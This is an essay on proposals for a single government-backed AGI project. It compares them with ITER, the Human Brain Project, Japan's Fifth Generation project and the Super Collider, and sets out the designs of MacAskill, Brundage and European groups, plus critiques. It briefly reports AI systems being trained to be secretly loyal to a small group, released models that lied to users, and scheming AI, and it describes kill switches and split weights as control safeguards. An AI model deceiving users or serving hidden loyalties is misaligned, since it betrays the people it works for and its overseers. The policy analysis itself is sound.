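# Four troubled megaprojects and the case for a single AGI project

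## The four projects and the idea of a single AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. A single AGI project would be one government-backed effort, national or international, that does all or most of the frontier AI development in its territory. Nobody runs one today. A few private companies lead the field, and the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that no government plans and schedules their work as the US government did for the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or the Apollo moon landings. Americans keep citing those precedents partly because of competition with China. In Europe the worry is more about money. *CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, judges that competing in large general-purpose models is too expensive for any single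 European actor. Some company leaders also like the idea of working together. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said it had always been his dream that developers would "maybe collaborate" scientifically as AGI came near (quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

The two usual labels for such a project are "Manhattan Project for AI" and "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that some twenty states run together. Miles Brundage warns in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that each label could refer to various things, and that different design choices may lead to very different outcomes. The membership could also vary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) concerns a project that several states would share, while Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*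 concerns a merger of Western efforts only.

Brundage also lists ITER, an international fusion reactor, among other possible analogies. This is one of the few direct links between the AGI debate and the four projects below. Few writers on AGI discuss the Human Brain Project, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project or the Superconducting Super Collider, so most comparisons between these projects and an AGI project are inferences from what auditors, evaluators and journalists wrote about the projects themselves.

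### The four projects

ITER is an experimental reactor under construction in the south of France. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of heat from fusion, the process that powers the Sun, using 50 megawatts of heating. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Their agreement dates from November 2006, and ITER's *10 years ago* (2016) traces the idea to a 1985 meeting in Geneva.

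The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 with European Union money. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, led it at first. It aimed to reconstruct the brain, piece by piece, in supercomputer models. EPFL's announcement, *The Human Brain Project Wins Top European Science Funding* (2013), ended with the promise of "a CERN for the brain", so the CERN label was in use before it was applied to AI.

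Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and ran it through ICOT, a new institute it set up jointly with private companies. The engineers wanted a computer that would use many processors at once to draw logical inferences from stored knowledge, rather than one with the conventional design of earlier generations. The project closed in March 1993.

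The Superconducting Super Collider was a US Department of Energy plan for a particle accelerator 53 miles around, in which two beams of protons would collide at far higher energies than any American machine could reach. *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider* (Webre, 1988) described it to Congress as basic physics with no expected near-term use. The department proposed the project to Congress in 1987, and Congress ended its funding in 1993.

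| Project | Sponsor | Dates | Promise | Original cost and completion date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Seven members: China, EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, US | Agreement 2006; still under construction | Ten times more fusion heat than heating power put in | €5 billion; 2015 | Research due to start in 2034, full fuel in 2039; Europe's share alone now €25.8 billion |
| Human Brain Project | European Commission, with national and other partners | 2013–2023 | A reconstruction of the human brain in supercomputers | €1.19 billion; 2023 | Ended on time with €607 million; no whole-brain simulation, but a lasting research platform |
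| Fifth Generation | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | 1982–1993 | A new kind of computer for reasoning over stored knowledge | No fixed total; about ten years | ¥54 billion over eleven years; working prototypes, little commercial use |
| Superconducting Super Collider | US Department of Energy | Proposed 1987; ended 1993 | Discovery of particles that existed only in theory | $5.3 billion; late 1990s | Estimate above $11 billion by June 1993; Congress cancelled funding that October |

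Sources differ on ITER's original schedule and cost. Johnston (2006), in *ITER fusion reactor gets final approval*, gave the target at the time of signing as completion by 2015 for €5 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* gives 2016 for the end of construction and 2020 for the first experiments, at an inflation-adjusted cost of $10 billion. The €25.8 billion figure is an October 2025 estimate by the European Court of Auditors, cited by Feore (2026) in *Brussels bets on fusion power*. It is about five times the 2006 price of the entire machine, and Europe pays a little under half of the construction cost. Inflation explains part of that gap, but surely not most of it.

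Sources also disagree about how much of the Human Brain Project's €607 million came from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a review for the European Commission, describes all of it as EU funding. But Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* puts the EU's part at €406 million, and the project's own brochure, *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023), includes partner contributions in the total. The €406 million figure is probably right.

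The Fifth Generation project had no fixed total budget to overrun. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reports that the ministry negotiated each year's budget separately with Japan's finance ministry, and that the total over eleven years was ¥54 billion. The Super Collider's estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion, according to *Federal Research* (1993), testimony by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The Department of Energy's own 1991 estimate was $8.25 billion, but GAO pointed out that it left out $1.2 billion that the department expected other sources to cover.

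### How they ended

The four projects ended in different ways, so calling them all failures is not enough. Anyone who uses them to argue about AGI has to specify which of those outcomes they fear.

Congress cancelled the Super Collider before it ran any experiments, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* attributes the vote to concern about rising costs. That left CERN's Large Hadron Collider as the only candidate for a new machine of this type. In 2012, physicists using it announced the likely discovery of the Higgs boson, the last missing piece of the standard theory of particles. American physicists had mixed feelings about the announcement, according to APS's *October 1993*.

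The Human Brain Project and the Fifth Generation project both ran to completion but missed the goals that had made them famous. How bad this looks depends on which goal one judges them by. The Human Brain Project did not simulate a whole human brain, a goal many scientists had thought far-fetched from the beginning. But Pipa and colleagues call its results impressive because they see its specific objective as building shared digital infrastructure for neuroscience, and the project did deliver such a platform, EBRAINS, which has thousands of users. They also concede that the brain "is still not fully understood".

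Assessments of the Fifth Generation are similarly split. In *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project*, Uchida (1994) reports that a high-level committee of the ministry rated the work highly on academic grounds but thought it too far from the market for companies to sell within a few years. Its major software ran only on ICOT's special machines and needed rewriting for ordinary ones. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Bibel (1992) argued that the public had mistaken a long-range vision for the project's final target. He put the economic impact at that point close to zero but considered economic impact an unfair test of basic research.

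ITER is still under way. Whether it is on schedule depends on its baseline, the officially approved scope, schedule and cost against which people measure overruns. The 2016 baseline called for a first plasma in 2025. The plan that managers proposed in 2024 starts research in 2034 and introduces deuterium and tritium, the real fusion fuel, in 2039. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* describes this as a delay of almost ten years. In ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), managers give a milder but also accurate account. They say that the 2025 first plasma would have been a brief low-energy test of little scientific value, and that the start of deuterium-tritium operation slips by only four years, from 2035.

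Work has gone well since then. In late November 2026 crews installed the seventh of the reactor's nine main modules. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), reports ITER's statement that assembly is six months ahead. This lead is measured against the 2024 plan, not the schedule promised in 2006.

### Terms

A megaproject is a one-off undertaking that costs about a billion dollars or more, takes years and involves many public and private parties. ITER and the Super Collider easily qualify. The Human Brain Project qualifies on its planned budget but not on the money it received. The Fifth Generation project does not qualify, since Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts its cost to about $417 million. It is included because, as a government programme to build machines that reason, it is the closest of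 the four to a single AGI project.

An overpromise is a public commitment to a result, date or cost that the evidence available at the time did not support. A missed deadline does not by itself prove an overpromise. ITER's managers blame part of their delay on the Covid-19 pandemic, which planners in 2016 could not have foreseen. They blame another part on planning that was "too optimistic", which sounds more like an overpromise. The Department of Energy came close to a clear overpromise in 1988, when it counted on $1.8 billion for the Super Collider from outside the federal budget. Webre noted that no prospective source had committed to major funding, and that even supporters of the machine found the assumption overly optimistic.

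Scientific credibility is the confidence of outside experts that a project's goal and method are sound. The Human Brain Project lost much of it in 2014, when several hundred scientists signed an open letter objecting to how it was run. But credible projects can still be cancelled. Congress cancelled the Super Collider even though Webre rated it the least risky of the accelerator designs then on offer.

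People use "lock-in" for several largely unrelated problems. Technical lock-in means being tied to a method or design after better ones appear. *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989) describes a Japanese software programme that ran from 1976 to 1981. Its teams kept building tools for an uncommon programming language, and for a way of working that interactive terminals were making obsolete, because the early plans required them.

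Commitment lock-in means continuing a project because of the money, jobs or prestige already invested in it. Webre had this danger in mind when advising Congress to cancel the Super Collider early if it was unlikely to reach construction, instead of continuing to pay for "a wasted task".

Power lock-in is lasting power over a technology by whoever controls the project that builds it. For example, a government that owned the only AGI project could use the resulting system to stop anyone else from building a rival. None of the four projects led to lock-in, because none produced anything that gave its owner power over other people. They therefore provide a lot of evidence about waste and delay but very little about this risk.

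### What is in dispute

Each project bears most directly on one disputed question about a single AGI project. For ITER, the question is whether governments can competently share control of a project when each pays for part of it and wants a say in it. For the Human Brain Project, it is how officials can judge a scientific promise. They had to decide whether to spend a billion euros on a claim about the brain before anyone could test it, and officials choosing an AGI plan would be in much the same position.

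The Fifth Generation project is the test case for whether a central plan locks a project into the wrong method. The *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* objected that "ten years of basic research cannot be tightly laid down in advance". The counterargument is that a project must commit to something to build anything. The Super Collider raises the political question of whether a legislature will keep funding a project year after year as the cost estimates rise.

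It is unclear how far these cases generalise, because a sample of four troubled projects leaves out the successful ones. A Swiss survey of big science, Horizons' *Knowledge and power*, lists ITER and the Human Brain Project alongside CERN, which has operated since 1954, and the Human Genome Project, which cost $2.7 billion against a budget of $3 billion. An AGI project might also resemble none of these, because companies are already building what the government would take over.

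Finally, delay is not obviously bad for an AGI project. For a fusion reactor or a particle accelerator, delay is almost entirely a drawback, but many people worry that AI is moving too fast. In the Davos exchange that New Savanna reproduces, the interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause on bigger models to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing. He answered, "I think so." For someone who shares that view, a delay as long as ITER's might serve part of an AGI project's purpose.

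## The case for one AGI project

The strongest reason to want a single AGI project is that it could pause to check a worrying model without being overtaken. Several companies now build systems of similar ability, so a company that pauses loses ground to its rivals. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks that merging the leading efforts would give developers "breathing room". A merged project would be far enough ahead to take its time over safety, and even a small rival that skipped safety work entirely couldn't catch up.

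The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar argument in the detailed design that the research group Forethought published in January 2026. His definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one: the system must do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He worries most about an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems speed up AI research. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months during that period could be hugely valuable, so he wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while. The project could also use that time to build helpful kinds of AI before the militarily dangerous ones.

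Brundage accepts that a pause could not last indefinitely. Its maximum length would depend on how capable the best developers outside the project were, which the project might have to guess.

The lead is supposed to come from pooling resources. Brundage points out that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one project today, which may not be the most advanced. Companies also keep their methods from one another, and he suspects their secrets only partly overlap, because one company's results fairly often surprise the others. MacAskill wants governments to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt.

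It's less clear that pooling across countries adds much. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000 combined. On those figures, merging the American companies would produce nearly all of the lead in computing, and adding the rest of the G7 would raise the American total by about 7%. Allies matter more for their researchers and for the chip supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of a machine that advanced chip factories need.

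Advocates also want allies involved so that no single government would control the most powerful technology in the world. MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of them. Each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is safer than one picked at random. He prefers such a coalition to a project under the United Nations, which would have more legitimacy but would give more to authoritarian states and could stall in the Security Council. Brundage would separate where the technology is located from who has power over it. He suggests requiring broad sign-off for high-stakes decisions and leaving some of them to people chosen at random.

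Another argument for a single project is that it could be easier to protect from theft. A trained model is a long list of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies the list has the model. A single project would have one set of security rules and more help from governments, whose intelligence agencies could regularly attack its defences to test them. It would still have several sites to guard, because none of the detailed designs puts everything in one place. MacAskill spreads the data centres across the founding countries, and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central facility for sensitive work and several computing hubs elsewhere. MacAskill also concedes that including more countries could make secrets harder to keep. Security is therefore a reason to prefer government involvement to private competition, but also a reason to prefer a purely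 American project to an international one.

### Four designs

The designs that advocates have worked out differ a great deal, and only MacAskill's includes an outright ban on rivals.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Frontier training outside the project | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought: "Intelsat for AGI" | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany; others can join | Votes follow investment; US holds 52% | Members need permission | Members buy shares |
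| Brundage: "CERN for AI" | US-led at first, eventually every country | Left open | Legal at first, perhaps not later | Companies and countries commit resources step by step |
| Petropoulos and colleagues: "CERN for AI" | EU states and close partners, with the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Board of member governments | Allowed | €30–35 billion over three years |
| Abecassis and colleagues: multinational partnership | Middle-sized AI powers, without the US or China | Member governments oversee an autonomous management | Allowed | Tens of billions of dollars for computing |

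### Intelsat as a model

MacAskill took his design from Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. AT&T, which dominated American telephony, wanted to build its own satellite system, and letting it do so would probably have been the fastest way to an international network. But most telephone traffic ran between America and Europe, so AT&T had little reason to serve poorer countries. The government wanted to win those countries over from communism. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the President, and told it to build a global system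 with other nations.

Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they received service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the hardware. Members' firms could expect contracts in proportion to investment only when they were competitive on price and quality.

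MacAskill is most interested in the voting rules. Intelsat used weighted voting, in which each member's votes were proportional to its share of expected traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed that it would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so they could not pass without some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

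Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It moved this fast because the United States had promised to renegotiate the terms later. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over the following years. Regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of its business, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

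MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat fits AGI better than the usual comparisons, CERN and the Manhattan Project, because companies will use AGI mainly to make money. CERN does basic science and the Manhattan Project made a weapon, but Intelsat ran a commercial service that also mattered strategically, and it paid its members back. It also gave the United States a reason to share, though the country could have built the system alone and its allies put no serious pressure on it to do otherwise. MacAskill and Hadshar consider this essential because no AGI plan will happen unless Washington likes it. They say planners should consider both Intelsat and CERN as models, and don't claim that Intelsat is clearly better.

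Intelsat is good evidence that governments can share ownership of a technology that already works, but weaker evidence that they can invent one together. The United States launched its first communications satellite in 1958, and COMSAT had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before anyone signed the 1964 agreements. MacAskill and Hadshar list other differences. Governments paid for much of the early satellite research, whereas private companies lead in AI. AGI would also matter far more to armies, and American arms-export rules already made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes.

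### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The nine founding members in MacAskill's design are the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of English-speaking countries, and four countries that the chip industry depends on. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its importance in chips, to make it easier for China to join later. He does not include China as a founder because he assumes the United States would refuse.

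The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders together 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models of their own. Later members, including large companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Those decisions include which company gets the development contract, what values the AI should have, and when to deploy a model or release its weights.

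The second condition matters more than it may seem, because companies can buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, slightly more than two-thirds, and could meet the first condition alone unless the treaty fixed its voting power separately. Everyone else's protection would then be the second condition, which would require the United States to win the support of five of the other eight founders.

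Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. They would also accept inspections to check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. MacAskill expects the threshold to change as the technology does. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would cut everyone else out of AI-related trade.

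The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The kill switches and divided weights would be safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the data centres once AGI exists.

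MacAskill argues that the United States would give up little by accepting this. It would share the cost, get priority access to the best chips and attract foreign researchers who might not want to help build an American monopoly. Allies could also threaten, for example, to withhold chip-making equipment or start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". He admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that AGI is close.

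The treaty would be temporary, like Intelsat's. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964, everyone expected the American advantage to shrink, so the allies could count on a better deal later. But AGI might make the leader's advantage grow. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for control now.

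MacAskill is tentative about the whole plan, partly because such a regime would be unusual and could concentrate power. He also lists reduced innovation among its disadvantages. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and doesn't plan to take this line of research further.

### Brundage's order of steps

Brundage writes less about votes and more about the order of the steps. His "5-4-5 plan" is named for its target levels on three published scales. The members would first reach level 5 security for model weights, enough to resist the most capable thieves. They would then work out level 4 safety, and only after that build level 5 capabilities. He puts security first because reckless actors would otherwise get the best ideas that the members pool.

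During the safety stage, companies would test one another's models for dangerous behaviour, which they rarely do now. They would merge their safety policies and ask the public how much risk is acceptable, for example whether the next advance justifies a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The project would then scale up, which Brundage calls the most dangerous step. It would shift computing power from safety research to training, and progress would probably speed up.

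He suggests starting small. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3%, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk at any one time. Commitments could also take effect only once enough others had signed. He admits the idea has a low "policy readiness level", because nobody has written a plan detailed enough to answer the natural objections.

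### Two designs without the United States

The European proposals start from a different fear. Abecassis and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, argue that countries without frontier AI have two bad options. They can buy American or Chinese systems and risk the supplier cutting them off or copying their data, or they can hold back and fall behind. Their blueprint, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, calls on these "bridge powers" to build frontier models together.

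Ten countries can share the cost of developing one model because that cost, unlike the cost of using it, does not grow with the number of users. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to almost $21 billion. They consider this affordable for a group of countries. They also calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure is generous because it includes people who left home long ago and may not want to return.

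Petropoulos and colleagues wrote their blueprint for a Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. Their institution would cost €30–35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres. Despite its name, it is modelled mainly on ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet, and borrows little from CERN. An ARPA-style agency picks unusually capable programme directors, gives them money and a deadline, and mostly leaves them alone. In the European version, each director would have three months to defend a plan before a panel of experts, then five to seven years to carry it out with partners in universities and companies.

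ARPA's open networks don't suit dangerous work, so Petropoulos and colleagues add a second track of in-house teams, which would handle anything sensitive, such as cybersecurity research, and most of the large models. At least a quarter of the institution's resources would go to basic research on making AI understandable and reliable, which Petropoulos and colleagues expect quick applications to crowd out otherwise. The institution would publish its early models openly, then license more dangerous ones to selected companies and run the most dangerous ones itself.

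They also reject CERN's legal form, a treaty organisation, which they consider too slow to set up. They recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for partnerships between governments and companies. It can take public and private money, pay competitive salaries and develop products.

Neither European design would create the breathing room that Brundage and MacAskill have in mind, because both leave American and Chinese companies free to continue, and a successful European project would add another competitor. Abecassis and colleagues answer that a responsible developer could start a race to the top, because talented researchers would prefer to work there. That might help, but it's a much weaker mechanism than a monopoly. The European designs count as single AGI projects mainly because Europe does so little frontier development that one institution could do most of Europe's share.

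### What advocates say about bureaucracy

All four designs treat bureaucracy as a serious danger. MacAskill considers it a safety problem as well as a waste, because an incompetent project could fall behind its competitors or lose control of its AI. He would give other countries real influence over only a few decisions and leave daily management to the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents this as the core idea of the plan. The arrangement would probably make the project faster, but it weakens the argument that shared control protects everyone, because whoever runs the project day to day will shape most of the choices that reach a vote.

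Petropoulos and colleagues want governments to set strategy but stay out of operations, an arrangement they credit to the European Space Agency. They worry that governments with control over individual programmes would steer money to their own industries. An executive director would choose the other directors and would need the board's permission to add layers of management. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that ARPA itself performed worse in later years as its bureaucracy grew.

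Petropoulos and colleagues' best example is EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that buys supercomputers for the EU. They admire how quickly it began operating, ten months after it was proposed. But it then adopted restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements that the law did not require. The European Court of Auditors, reporting on 2023, found that it had recruited only 21 additional staff, for a total of 36. Petropoulos and colleagues blame unclear governance and want the founding rules to state who does the hiring. EuroHPC told the auditors that it had few administrators and that the specialists it needed were rare. Better rules would fix unclear governance but not the shortage of administrators and specialists, and people who can build frontier AI are surely harder to hire than supercomputer experts.

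Brundage acknowledges that his project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would let companies do whatever they do better, and avoid voting rules that favour the lowest common denominator. A member with a secret AI programme could also use its votes to slow the others down. He wants planners to decide in advance how to shut the project down if it fails, which none of the other three designs treats as a main concern.

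Brundage also addresses the best-known failure of this kind, the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. He agrees that his idea resembles it and might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences in AI's favour: the technology began in companies rather than in an army, and very few firms can make the equipment it needs. Abecassis and colleagues list ITER among their precedents, with CERN, Airbus and Intelsat, but don't examine what went wrong at ITER. They ask for "agile" governance without the long search for consensus that has slowed some earlier projects. They also suggest letting members pay partly by providing components or services instead of cash, as ITER's members already do.

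### What governments did instead

In 2024 the popular label in Washington for a government AGI project was the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commission mostly wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would pay competitors rather than merge them.

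In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, likening it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train AI models for science and use them to run experiments. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Genesis is not the single AGI project that advocates want, because these companies still compete with one another on frontier models while helping with the programme.

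Europe's promise was closer to the advocates' idea. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, then seeking a second term as President of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Petropoulos and colleagues wrote their blueprint partly in response. The Commission eventually split the idea into a research programme and a set of data centres.

The research half is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. It connects existing laboratories and has no large central site. Its budget is about one three-hundredth of what Petropoulos and colleagues asked for. Scientists who had campaigned for a CERN for AI complained that RAISE falls far short. One long-standing campaigner, Holger Hoos, co-wrote the Oxford blueprint, which also came out in November 2025. The blueprint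 calls for a few core facilities, fewer than there are member states, because talent must be concentrated to reach a critical mass. It also warns against weak coordination and short-term funding.

The other half is much bigger. The EU already had "AI Factories", supercomputing centres that support start-ups and academics. Petropoulos and colleagues found these far too small for frontier work, because the programme would spend at most €400 million on one site, enough for about 5,000 of the best chips, while companies such as OpenAI were building clusters of more than 100,000. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced €20 billion for larger "gigafactories", and the Commission called the scheme "akin to a CERN for AI". Late that year Abecassis and colleagues were counting on five of them by 2027, each with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips.

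The €20 billion is more than half of what Petropoulos and colleagues wanted for their whole institution. But the gigafactories are public-private data centres that will serve separate companies and research groups. Europe has planned the computers that a CERN for AI would need, but not the staff or the shared research programme.

Demis Hassabis has also moved towards something less ambitious. In a Davos exchange reproduced by New Savanna, he described an "international CERN equivalent for AI" in which the best researchers would take the final steps to AGI together, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. He added that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Fortune (2026) reported that in April he was still calling for more coordination between countries, while conceding that geopolitics made it very hard.

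Hassabis's concrete proposal, made in July, leaves the companies separate. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his plan for an American-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry. It would be patterned on FINRA, which regulates Wall Street brokers under government oversight and is funded by the firms themselves. If it worked, the body would provide some of Brundage's breathing room without a merger. But Hassabis had said at Davos that a pause would be useless unless the whole world agreed on at least minimum standards. A body led by the United States and funded by the labs would not meet that condition unless China's developers went along with it.

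## The case against one AGI project

Critics of a single AGI project mostly agree with its advocates that competition tempts developers to neglect safety. But they doubt that a merger would reduce that temptation much, and several worry more about what the merged project could do with its power.

The most careful version of this view comes from Forethought, the research group behind MacAskill's design. In December 2024 it published an analysis by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of what would change if the United States merged its AGI developers or shut down all but one. Their firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way, but their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

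### Racing, security and power

A merger would end competition between American companies, but Davidson and Hadshar think this would help less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Rivals also do useful things, such as looking for faults in each other's systems and publishing safety research to appear responsible.

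A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling computing power should lengthen the American lead, but China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced, and possibly less inventive. And if the government had presented the project to the public as a way to beat China, politicians might find it harder to stop when it mattered most. This is a serious problem for Brundage and MacAskill, because a lead improves safety only if the people in charge are willing to give it up by slowing down.

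The effect on security is just as uncertain. One project might be easier to defend, but it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. It might even have more weak points, for example if the government replaced three companies of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000.

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the knowledge and motive to expose misconduct, so someone could more easily train an AI system to be secretly loyal to a small group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse AI. And it would be closer to the government than any one of several companies could be, because one President would have to deal with all the companies. All this would make extreme outcomes, such as a coup or a permanent dictatorship, more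 likely.

Good design could reduce the danger. For example, the project could be limited to training and safety-testing the basic models, while many companies adapted and sold them. But these rules would last only as long as the people in charge kept them, whereas competition restrains companies whether they like it or not. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would "stop a centralized project from ignoring the checks and balances" once it was powerful. MacAskill's kill switches and divided weights, proposed about a year later, are one possible answer, if engineers can make them work.

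Their conclusion also depends on how dangerous they think AI itself is. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%, and they admit they haven't modelled the trade-off between this risk and the risk of tyranny. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% might reasonably accept a higher risk of tyranny in exchange for a longer pause.

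### Replies to Davidson and Hadshar

In one of the best replies, a reader on the forum LessWrong compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. Each extra project adds draws. The reader thinks destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so a single misaligned system could be fatal. If each project carried an independent 5% risk of disaster, five projects would carry a combined risk of about 23%.

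The paper answers that more projects also mean more chances of finding a solution. One responsible company could change everyone's behaviour by showing that standard training methods produce scheming AI, or that careful development can be profitable. It argues that five projects, two of which had solved the problem, would be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

The disagreement is about whether a good result would spread to the other projects. The reader doubted it, because companies rarely share safety methods that would help a competitor's products. Later events supported this doubt. Several companies released models that lied to users, and customers kept using them because they were so capable. One author agreed that this was discouraging, and said that other conversations had also made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably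 better than one, but also probably better than six.

A similar calculation applies to theft. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the thief might divide the effort and have only a 33% chance against each, but a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. A reader made up these numbers, but several projects are only as secure as the weakest. The authors replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and that the US government could probably protect between two and five projects to a high standard.

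Another objection is that centralising would slow AI progress, which is a benefit to anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast. John Wentworth, whom another reader credits with the argument, thinks the slowdown would be large. Davidson and Hadshar had counted bureaucracy as a drawback because it could shrink the lead over China. They accepted that Wentworth's position was reasonable, but disliked a slowdown that makes people less competent at everything, including safety.

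This led to the closest thing in the debate to an argument from megaprojects. Someone asked whether central control had slowed the American nuclear programme. The answer was that the Manhattan Project had clearly sped things up, because practically nobody in the West was working on a bomb before it, but that fusion was different. In the 1960s there were many small fusion projects, and people were learning quickly. Then supporters of the tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber used in ITER, persuaded governments to build a few very large ones, and progress "slowed to a crawl".

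Another reader objected that fusion may have centralised because it was hard, since it had been waiting for better magnets, materials and electronics. The reply was that many of today's fusion companies, about half by a rough count from Wikipedia, use other designs from the 1960s that central funding had left untested for decades. Neither side settled the matter. But AI today looks more like fusion in the 1960s than like the atomic bomb in 1942, because many teams are already working on it.

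### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) defends an arrangement much closer to the present one. Companies would build AGI under government rules, while people, funds and governments all over the world bought their shares. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with ten votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI, and founders might get shares with 1,000 votes. Even America's rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country, which would give their elites a reason to want the company to succeed.

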